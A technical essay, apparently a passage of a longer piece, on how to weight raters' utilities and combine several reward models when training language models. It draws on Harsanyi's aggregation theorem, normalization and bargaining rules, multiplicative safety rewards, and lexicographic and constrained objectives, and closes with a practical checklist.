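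The sceptics are right that preferences over lotteries do not show how one person's utility compares with another's. If there is a fact about how they compare, a developer would have to find it from other evidence, such as what people say about how much an answer helped them. If there is no such fact, the system still has to choose between *A*, *B* and *C*. Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that a rational person must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility", even without the facts to support them.

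Philosophers disagree about what this implies. Broome thought the aggregation theorem presupposes comparisons between people, and Richard Jeffrey thought it implies them. Jacob Nebel thinks it does neither, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him. Börgers and Choo treat the weights as a description of the planner. A planner who is indifferent between *A* and *C* shows that they are willing to trade rater 1's whole range for rater 2's, whatever the raters feel. A sceptic can therefore use any of the following rules to share influence, without claiming that the rule measures anything.

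### Scaling every rater from 0 to 1

The best-known rule sets each rater's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and then adds:

$$V(x)=\sum_i\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}.$$

Each weight is 1 divided by the rater's range. Doubling a rater's utilities also doubles the range, so the weighted utilities stay the same. In the example, both raters' utilities already run from 0 to 1, and *B* wins. The rule also prevents someone with very strong feelings from deciding everything, which is a reason to use it even if people's ranges really differ.

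Economists call the rule relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive it from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of Arrow's axioms makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens object that we can learn how strongly someone prefers *A* to *B* only by comparing them with other options, as a standard gamble does. So they weaken the axiom to let the group's ranking depend on strength of preference.

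Karni and Weymark get the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a rater's preference as a difference in the probability of getting that rater's favourite option instead of their worst. Under the added axiom, the collective must be indifferent whenever exactly two raters care about a choice and their preferences are opposite and equally strong. Rater 1 prefers *A* to *C* and rater 2 prefers *C* to *A*, both with a strength of 1, so the collective must value *A* and *C* equally, and therefore $w_1=w_2$. With more raters, the same argument applies to every pair of them, provided that each rater has a preference between some two lotteries that leave all the other raters indifferent.

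The proof is short because the axiom already assumes that everyone's range counts the same, which is nearly all that is needed for the proof. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this assumption is a moral judgment, and they do not claim that their result is a compelling argument for the rule.

Karni had reached an equivalent rule in 1998 by comparing levels of utility instead of gains. He assumed that everyone is equally well off with their own favourite option and equally badly off with their own worst, and likewise for any given mixture of the two. Börgers and Choo start from the rate at which the planner trades one person's chance of a favourite option against another's. They assume that:

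- this rate depends only on the preferences of the two people involved, which rules out extra weight for minorities;
- it stays the same if people change their minds only about options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others, which rules out penalties for bad taste;
- the planner treats everyone alike.

The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so with three raters there would have to be more than 18 responses.

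Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers a society that divides up resources. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility they would get from having everything. If a dictator takes everything and the others get nothing, with a utility of 0, the outcome is worth the dictator's weight times the dictator's utility. Requiring this value to be the same whoever the dictator is fixes the weights.

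This rule suits a computing budget better than a set of responses, because one rater's favourite response may please other raters too. Its weights also depend on how much there is to divide, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose one user's utility equals their hours of computing time, and another's equals the square root of theirs. With 100 hours to divide, their maximum utilities are 100 and 10, so the second user's weight is ten times the first's. With 400 hours, the maximums are 400 and 20, so the second user's weight is twenty times the first's.

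### Equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* objects that scaling by range depends only on the two extremes. The paper is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same. Sophie is 99 percent sure of a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony and the best is ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 percent to a theory that forbids every lie. Scaling by range makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

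Raters can differ in the same way. Scaling by range lets a rater who sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable dominate one who keeps 0 and 1 for rare extremes. The first rater sees a full-range difference between the options in many choices, while the second sees very little difference in most.

The paper proposes dividing each rater's utilities by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across the responses, so that $w_i=1/\sigma_i$ and everyone has the same variance. One argument for this is geometric. We can plot a rater's utilities as a point in a space with one axis for each response. A rater who is indifferent between all the responses has the same coordinate on every axis and no influence on the result. The straight-line distance from a rater's point to the nearest point of indifference is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal variance puts every rater at the same distance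 from having no influence.

The result depends on how we measure distance. Using the largest difference on any one axis gives scaling by range again, and adding up the absolute differences gives a third rule. The paper argues for straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but acknowledges that this is not obviously correct.

The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. We measure how much the decisions improve, by a rater's own lights, when that rater gets a tiny amount of extra weight. Under assumptions of ignorance about which options and preferences will turn up, the improvement is the same for every rater only if the variances are equal. But even a precise notion of "equal say" doesn't determine a single rule, because we could instead count how often the extra weight changes the decision, ignoring how much the change matters to the rater. In that case, the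 average gap between two options has to be equal across raters.

### Which responses to count

All these rules depend on which options are on the list. To see this, we can add either of two poor responses to the example. Response *D* has a utility of 0 for rater 1 and 0.4 for rater 2, and response *E* has −1 and 0. Neither can win, because *B* is at least as good as each of them for both raters and strictly better for rater 1. The table gives the ratio $w_1/w_2$ and the winner. It includes a rule that sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. Amartya Sen suggested this rule to show that there is no special reason to consider scaling by range fair.

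| Rule | *A*, *B*, *C* | With *D* added | With *E* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1.00, *B* | 1.00, *B* | 0.50, *C* |
| Equal variance | 0.98, *B* | 0.82, *C* | 0.53, *C* |
| Sen's rule | 0.82, *C* | 1.06, *B* | 0.30, *C* |

With *D* on the list, *B* scores highest under equal range and *C* scores highest under equal variance. *D* is another middling response for rater 2, so it lowers the standard deviation of rater 2's utilities from 0.41 to 0.36 and raises rater 2's weight. It doesn't change either rater's range. *E* widens rater 1's range because rater 1 dislikes it so much. This halves the differences between the other responses on rater 1's scale, so *C* now ranks above *B* under equal range.

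Karni and Weymark acknowledge that such reversals are arguably a defect of relative utilitarianism. The defect is serious for language models, because a developer can always sample more responses. Even adding exact copies of a response can change the variances, though not the ranges.

Scaling separately for each choice makes things worse. When there are only two options, all these rules give 1 to the option a rater prefers and 0 to the other, so the system follows the majority. Its choices can form a cycle, as the majority's preferences between *a*, *b* and *c* did earlier. The system also treats every choice as equally important to every rater, whether the prompt is about medication or a poem.

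A better approach is to scale each rater once, over a fixed list of outcomes from many prompts. This requires the gambles between prompts described earlier, and someone must decide which outcomes go on the list and how much each counts. Those choices still affect the weights, but a new response to one prompt no longer does.

### Bargaining

The developer could instead ask what the raters would agree to. The mathematician John Nash's solution starts from a fallback, which gives each rater a utility $d_i$ if they fail to agree. It picks the lottery that maximises the product of their gains,

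$$(U_1-d_1)(U_2-d_2).$$

Doubling a rater's utilities doubles every product, so the choice of units doesn't affect the solution. If the fallback gives both raters 0, the solution is a lottery with a 5/6 chance of *B* and a 1/6 chance of *C*. The raters' expected utilities are 0.58 and 0.50.

Diffractor explains in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that any agreement that leaves no way to help one rater without hurting another also maximises some weighted sum. We can therefore work backwards from the agreement to the weights. For Nash's solution, each rater's weight is 1 divided by that rater's gain, so the ratio of the weights here is 6/7. At that ratio *B* and *C* tie, so the weights alone do not determine the lottery.

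If the fallback is instead a stock reply worth 0.5 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2, the solution becomes a 5/6 chance of *B* and a 1/6 chance of *A*, and the ratio rises to 4/3. Rater 1 gains influence only because they have less to lose if the talks fail. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes a related rule that scales each person's utility by how much they would pay to move from the fallback to full control. With the stock reply as the fallback, that rule gives a ratio of 2, and *A* wins.

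Bargaining makes sense for parties who could walk away. Hired raters don't negotiate with one another, so the developer would have to invent the fallback, and therefore the weights. Maximising the product separately for each choice also violates independence. A developer who wants to keep premise 3 would have to take the weights from one bargain and hold them fixed.

### Setting the weights openly

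None of these rules is neutral, so the choice of weights is partly political. A developer can make this choice easier to discuss by deciding separately how to set the units and how much influence each person or group gets. The units could be set, for example, by scaling each rater's range over a published list of outcomes.

The shares matter even when nobody disputes the units. Suppose 60 raters have rater 1's utilities and 40 have rater 2's. Counting each rater equally gives a ratio of 1.5, and *A* wins. Counting the two groups equally gives a ratio of 1, and *B* wins. If the groups make up 45 and 55 percent of the users, weighting them by those percentages gives a ratio of 0.82, and *C* wins.

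Recent work on learning from several groups' comparisons leaves the choice of weights to someone else. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024, since revised), Zhong, Gao and colleagues record which party made each comparison and fit a separate reward for each party. They assume the rewards share some structure, so data from one party can improve the estimates for another. They then combine the rewards by adding them, multiplying them as in Nash's bargaining solution, or taking the lowest. They state that the parties and their weights come from outside the method.

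In their main example, half the population gives three responses rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooling the comparisons gives all three responses the same reward. If each half has its own reward, maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two rewards selects the middle response. Under a weighted sum, the middle response can at best tie with the others, like the balanced answer in the earlier political example. Even with explicit shares, the units of the rewards still matter, because Bradley–Terry rewards give more influence to parties that answer more consistently.

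Raters who know the rule may also stop answering honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kleine Buening and colleagues that such methods can be vulnerable to strategic answers. Scaling by range has the same weakness. In the three-response example, *B* wins under honest reports, and rater 2 gets a utility of 0.4. If rater 2 instead reports a utility of 0.2 for *B*, *B* scores 0.9 while *A* and *C* tie at 1. A coin toss between *A* and *C* then gives rater 2 an expected utility of 0.5.

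Whatever weights a developer chooses, it can easily check how much the result depends on them. If every rater likes the same response best, that response wins under all positive weights, so the choice among them doesn't matter. *B* wins only if the raters' weights are close, with a ratio between 6/7 and 4/3. The developer can publish this interval and the units it depends on.

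## Adding up several reward models

Developers also add scores that measure different qualities instead of different people's preferences. A team might fit one reward model to judgments of helpfulness and another to judgments of harmlessness, and then train a language model on

$$r(x,y)=w_1\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+w_2\,r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y).$$

Combining several objectives into one by a fixed weighted sum is called linear scalarization. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier work on RLHF with several objectives used it. Harsanyi's theorem seems to justify it if we replace raters with objectives.

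### The argument for fixed weights

In Pitis's argument, each objective has its own ranking of lotteries, such as the ranking of someone who cares only about harmlessness. If these rankings and the overall ranking all satisfy the VNM axioms, and the overall ranking also satisfies Pareto indifference, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Pitis chooses Pareto indifference over a stronger condition so that the overall ranking can oppose an individual with terrible preferences, such as a sociopath. Similarly, a developer can give a negative weight to a model that scores toxicity.

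The weights must also be the same in every context. Suppose a developer gives harmlessness a weight of 3 on medical prompts and 1 on coding prompts, and the two kinds are equally common. Model A is one unit more harmless than model B on medical prompts and one unit less harmless on coding prompts, and they are equally helpful. The models tie on both objectives on average, but the developer's rule scores A higher by (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which violates Pareto indifference. A developer who thinks that harm matters more in medical answers has to change the harmlessness score itself, so that a unit on a medical prompt counts three times as much. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt do not provide that information, but the gambles between prompts described earlier would.

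Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which combinations of objectives a single reward can express. They study agents that act over many steps and receive a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Each policy has an expected total reward under each objective, and a rule for combining objectives uses these totals to rank all policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. It follows that no single Markovian reward can express four familiar rules, except in special cases.

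| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward can still express it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, with later ones used only to break ties | The objectives that distinguish policies all rank them the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
| Worst case | By the lowest of the totals | One objective is always the lowest |
| Threshold count | By how many objectives reach a set level | Every policy reaches the same levels |
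| Constraint | By the first objective until it reaches a set level, then by the second | All policies are on the same side of the level, or both objectives rank them alike |

The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but needs its own proof. That theorem covers all lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, but an agent's policies produce only some of the lotteries over a possibly infinite set of histories.

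The theorem requires a reward to rank all policies correctly. If a developer only needs the reward to rank one particular policy highest, some Markovian reward will work, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

Neither this theorem nor Pitis's argument shows that a developer should want a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate consider only rules that depend on each objective's average, which already assumes Pareto indifference. Multiplying helpfulness by safety for each response also gives a single reward, but their theorem does not cover it, because two policies with the same average helpfulness and safety can have different average products.

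### When one objective changes what another is worth

OpenAI has used such a reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that went into GPT-5. For prompts that raise safety questions, one model scores how well a response follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and a refusal can earn a high score by offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product,

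$$r=h\cdot s,$$

so a severe violation gets nothing however helpful it is.

Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores conflicts with Pareto indifference. Consider two coin flips, where one gives either a helpful, safe answer or a useless, dangerous one, and the other gives either a helpful, dangerous answer or a useless, safe one. If every score is 0 or 1, both flips average 1/2 for helpfulness and 1/2 for safety, so Pareto indifference requires a tie. But the product of the scores averages 1/2 for the first flip and 0 for the second.

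The earlier example of brevity and sources used the same pair of flips, but each utility there belonged to a rater, and it was hard to see why the collective should prefer one flip to the other when no rater did. Here there is a good reason, because clarity does not make instructions for a bomb even partly good. The moral case for Pareto is also weaker, since overriding a rater may wrong the rater, but helpfulness cannot be wronged. For objectives that interact like this, premise 4 seems false.

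If safety has twice the weight of helpfulness, the sum ranks every fully safe answer above every severe violation, because the safe answers score at least 2 and the violations at most 1. But it still ranks the violations by how helpful they are. If all the answers a model samples for some prompt are severe violations, training on the sum pushes the model towards the most helpful of them, while the product gives them all 0.

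The developer could also redefine helpfulness to count only help that is acceptable to give. A dangerous answer would then score 0 on both objectives, and adding the scores may work. But the people who judge helpfulness would also have to judge safety, so the two objectives would no longer be separate.

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, models trained with the method were more helpful than models trained to refuse unsafe requests. They were also safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. These results support the method as a whole, but they do not separate the effect of multiplying the scores from that of the other changes.

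### Whether the scores share a scale

Even when objectives do not interact, adding their rewards requires each reward to be a VNM utility for its objective, and a Bradley–Terry reward may not be one. The developer also has to know how the units of the reward models compare.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network to produce both a Bradley–Terry score and predicted ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. One version of their method averages the Bradley–Terry score with the attribute scores. Raising one of two equally scored responses by one Bradley–Terry unit increases its predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 73 percent, while a unit of an attribute score is one point on a rating scale. A plain average sets an exchange rate between these units that neither kind of data justifies.

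The accuracy of each model also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained an attribute model and a Bradley–Terry model separately and averaged their scores, the attribute model was weak because good ratings are scarce. Using the average to pick the best of many sampled responses worked less well than using a Bradley–Terry score alone, although the average did help in reinforcement learning. Training both models on one shared network fixed much of this, and that network's Bradley–Terry score alone then did about as well as the average.

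Differences in scale can also distort training. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, found that a plain average over-optimised the easy objectives and sacrificed others. Nonlinear combinations gave more balanced results, and mapping every score to a range from 0 to 1 made training more efficient. In contrast, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that nonlinear combinations made training unstable. The two findings probably do not conflict, because *C-MORAL* changes how rewards are combined before the training algorithm uses them, whereas the other paper applied nonlinear formulas inside the algorithm, where they interfered with a step that limits how far each update can move the policy.

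### Passing rewards through a log-sigmoid

An earlier proposal changes each score before adding. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response for each prompt and call another response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of this is $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$. They want a model that answers as the original model would if we kept only its good responses. The probability of each response should then be proportional to its original probability times its chance of being good. Ordinary RLHF with $\beta=1$ multiplies the original probability by $e^{r}$ instead, so the two match if training uses

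$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

in place of $r$. Below the reference, $u$ rises almost as fast as the reward. Above it, $u$ soon levels off.

Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference 99 percent of the time and a second response 99.9 percent of the time. Training on the raw reward multiplies the second response's odds relative to the first by ten, while training on $u$ multiplies them by 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, so the smaller change seems right.

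With several objectives, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If raters judge each objective independently once the prompt and response are fixed, the chance of this is the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u=\sum_i\log\sigma(r_i-r_{i,\text{ref}}).$$

For example, one response might have a 90 percent chance of being good on each of two objectives, while another has a 45 percent chance on one and 99 percent on the other. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both, because the second response's excellent score makes up for its poor one. The transformed sum favours the first response, because it has an 81 percent chance of being good on both objectives, against 45 percent for the second.

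This affects premise 2 because the log-sigmoid is not a positive affine transformation, so the raw and transformed rewards cannot both be VNM utilities for the same preferences. A developer who thinks the transformation corrects the intervals cannot claim that Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the raw rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley–Terry rewards are not automatically utilities.

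The theorem could support adding the transformed rewards if they were VNM utilities, but the derivation does not show that they are. It relies on the form of the drift penalty, not on anyone's preferences over gambles. For example, a coin flip between a response that is 99 percent likely to be good and one that is 1 percent likely to be good produces a good answer half the time. Its average $u$ is −2.3, lower than the −0.9 of a single response that is 40 percent likely to be good. Someone who wants as many good answers as possible still prefers the flip, so their VNM utility is the chance itself, not its logarithm. With two objectives and independent judgments, that utility is the product of two chances, the same form as OpenAI's reward.

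The transformation also needs a zero point for each prompt's scores. Comparisons do not fix one, so the reference response supplies it. When Wang and colleagues left it out, results were worse than with raw rewards. For harmlessness they used stock refusals as the reference, and for helpfulness a high percentile of the original model's responses. Lowering the reference for one objective makes its score level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. The references therefore affect how much each objective counts, as weights do, and a developer has to justify them in the same way.

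In experiments with a small language model, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards at every distance from the original model. A response counted as a win only if it was better than the original model's typical response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues derived the method from a very similar goal, so the experiment shows that the method achieves its goal, but not whether the goal is right.

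### Objectives that look ahead differently

Agents raise a further problem, because one objective may concern the present and another the distant future. A discount factor of 0.9 means each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives with equal weights gives these values.

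| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same four values, so it puts off work again. It never starts working and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values that the two objectives give to a plan that starts tomorrow. Tomorrow, the agent will rank such plans by $w_1V_1+w_2V_2$. Today, each objective discounts its value by its own factor, $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$, so the agent ranks the plans by $w_1\gamma_1V_1+w_2\gamma_2V_2$. If both weights are non-zero, the two rankings agree for every pair of plans only when $\gamma_1=\gamma_2$. Pitis proves that if objectives may have different discount factors and each can affect the result, no overall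 ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency together. Dynamic consistency requires today's ranking of tomorrow's plans to match tomorrow's ranking.

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent works. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, but its reward is no longer Markovian.

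This lets the first day's preferences control the whole future. After ten days, the weight of play is less than 0.3 percent of the weight of work, even if the agent's users have come to value play more. Pitis therefore suggests gradually shifting the inherited weights towards the current ones, which sacrifices a little consistency. In the example, the agent still plays once and then works if the shift is slow enough.

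None of this affects a model that writes a single answer and stops. For agents, a developer can avoid the problem by giving every objective the same discount factor, but then has to explain why that factor suits all of them.

### Other rules and the premises they drop

A developer who does not want a weighted sum has to reject at least one premise. Besides denying that the scores are VNM utilities, the developer has these main options.

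| Rule | Premise it drops |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | Continuity |
| Hard limit on an average | Independence and continuity |
| Lowest, or power mean, of the objectives' averages | Independence |
| Product, lowest, or power mean of each response's scores | Pareto indifference |
| Allowing "cannot compare" as an answer | Completeness |

**Lexicographic order.** Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. If preferences satisfy every VNM axiom except continuity, expected utility still describes them, but each utility is a list of numbers, and we compare lists as a dictionary orders words. Shakerinava and colleagues add an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. The list then has two entries, the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected utility of everything else.

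Such an agent prefers a plan that is 99.91 percent safe to one that is 99.90 percent safe, however much more useful the second plan is. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so the second entry would rarely matter. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that the rule suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon.

Hard constraints can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose answers are harmful at most 1 percent of the time. Model A gives harmful answers 2 percent of the time and scores 10 for helpfulness. Model B is never harmful and scores 5. A breaks the limit, so B ranks higher. Then mix each model half and half with a model that refuses everything, and so is never harmful and scores 0. The mixture with A is harmful 1 percent of the time and scores 5, while the mixture with B is never harmful and scores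 2.5. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with A ranks higher, which reverses the original order.

The best policy under a constraint may have to act at random, and it may depend on where the agent starts. Lexicographic agents have neither problem. Shakerinava and colleagues also compare the rules on a route past a dangerous area. An agent with a weighted sum, which puts a fixed penalty on risk, takes a shortcut through part of the area. A lexicographic agent goes around it, and a constrained agent does either, depending on the limit.

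**Power means.** Xiong and Singh combine positive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_m$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, by

$$\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

With $p=1$ the weighted power mean is a weighted average, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest reward. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two equally weighted objectives, and another scores 0.45 on both. The first policy ranks higher with $p=1$, by 0.50 to 0.45, and the second ranks higher with $p=-1$, by 0.45 to 0.18. Xiong and Singh apply the formula to each objective's average reward over a policy's responses, so they give up the independence axiom.

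Pitis describes another interpretation, in which Harsanyi's theorem implies that scores are not VNM utilities if the right way to combine them is to add nonlinear functions of them. On this view, the developer keeps the premises about the combined preference and corrects the scores, as with the log-sigmoid. Like the rules for the worst-off group, power means need a zero for each scale. Xiong and Singh set the zero by assuming that every objective has the same known average under some base policy, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

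In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer "incomparable" when neither option is better because the objectives conflict. Their model gives each option a utility on every objective. The "incomparable" answer becomes more likely as the difference in utility between the two options varies more across objectives.

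Suppose one option leads by two units on speed and trails by two on safety. With one setting of the model's constants, people call the pair incomparable 82 percent of the time. If the option leads by two units on both, they prefer it 73 percent of the time. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to overall comparisons, the conflicting pair would look like two equally good options. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with basic properties of this kind has a convex loss, so training may settle on a fit that is not the best. And because the resulting ranking is incomplete, it usually leaves a set of policies that nobody can rank, from which someone still has to choose.

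### Balanced policies and mixtures

Maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a compromise. Suppose a model has three possible ways of answering. A frank answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for caution, a guarded answer scores 0 and 1, and a balanced answer scores 0.4 on both. Neither of the other answers is at least as good as the balanced one on both objectives. But if the weights add up to 1, the balanced answer always scores 0.4 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never has the highest score. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that weighted sums cannot always express what a user wants.

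This changes if the model can choose its answer at random. Flipping a coin between the frank and guarded answers gives an average of 0.5 on each objective, which is higher than the balanced answer's score on either. With random policies, the averages a model can reach form a convex set, so every policy that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if a rule always favours an improvement on one objective when the others stay the same, the best policy under that rule mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such mixtures can be fairer than any single deterministic policy.

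Setting the weights may still not be enough to produce the mixture. With equal weights, the frank answer, the guarded answer and every mixture of them score 0.5, so nothing makes training stop at an even split. Xiong and Singh deal with this by solving a series of weighted-sum problems with changing weights and combining the results.

The mixture gives each user a single answer, so half of them get one with no caution and the other half get one with no help. If the scores are VNM utilities and Pareto holds, this is better than always giving the balanced answer. A developer who finds that absurd should conclude that the scores have the wrong intervals or that the objectives interact, and either problem makes a weighted sum of those scores the wrong objective.

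### When later uses need different weights

Weights that suit one use may not suit another. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls the resulting loss a "capability tax". Suppose a model gives two answers equally often before training. One scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for caution, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.8. The developer trains with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on caution, so their weighted scores are 0.76 and 0.40. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model gives the first answer 97 percent of the time.

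A hospital then wants weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With these weights, the answers are worth 0.34 and 0.70, and the trained model averages 0.35. The hospital could sample several answers and pick the best with its own weights, but it would need about 26 samples for an even chance of seeing the second answer. With the original model, one sample would be enough. Gans proves that whenever the two sets of weights favour different answers, a weak enough drift penalty makes the trained model worse than a system that learns the weights first and then picks the best answer.

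That comparison favors the second system by letting it choose from everything the original model might produce. Gans accepts that building the weights in makes sense when the objective is stable or sampling many answers takes too much compute. A stronger drift penalty also reduces the loss if the weights later change.

Linear sums have a practical advantage here. Xiong and Singh describe a 2024 result by Shi and colleagues for the case where a developer has trained a separate model $\pi_i$ for each objective, with the same reference model and drift penalty. For weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the best model for the weighted sum gives each response a probability proportional to

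$$\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}.$$

The developer can therefore change the weights without retraining, but has to run several models at once. The formula does not hold for other power means.

### Before adding reward models

1. Look for interactions. Compare a flip between "good on both objectives" and "bad on both" with a flip between "good on one" and "good on the other". If one flip is clearly better, combine those objectives into a single score, for example by multiplying them.
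2. Run the coin-flip test on each reward model, with raters who attend only to its objective. If the model predicts their choices badly, correct its scores before adding them.
3. State what one unit of each score means, and choose the weights in those units. Check them against a few trade-offs that someone can judge, including trade-offs between different kinds of prompt.
4. If the formula is not a plain sum of the original scores, record where each scale has its zero and why.
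5. Measure the accuracy of each reward model on new comparisons, and leave out any model that makes the total less accurate.
6. For an agent, use one discount factor for every objective, or store the changing weights.
7. If no amount of one objective should make up for a failure on another, use a constraint or a lexicographic order, and accept that Harsanyi's theorem no longer supports the result.
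8. Read individual responses as well as averages, to see whether the model is alternating between extremes.
9. Keep the separate reward models and the model from before this training, so that someone with different needs can choose other weights.
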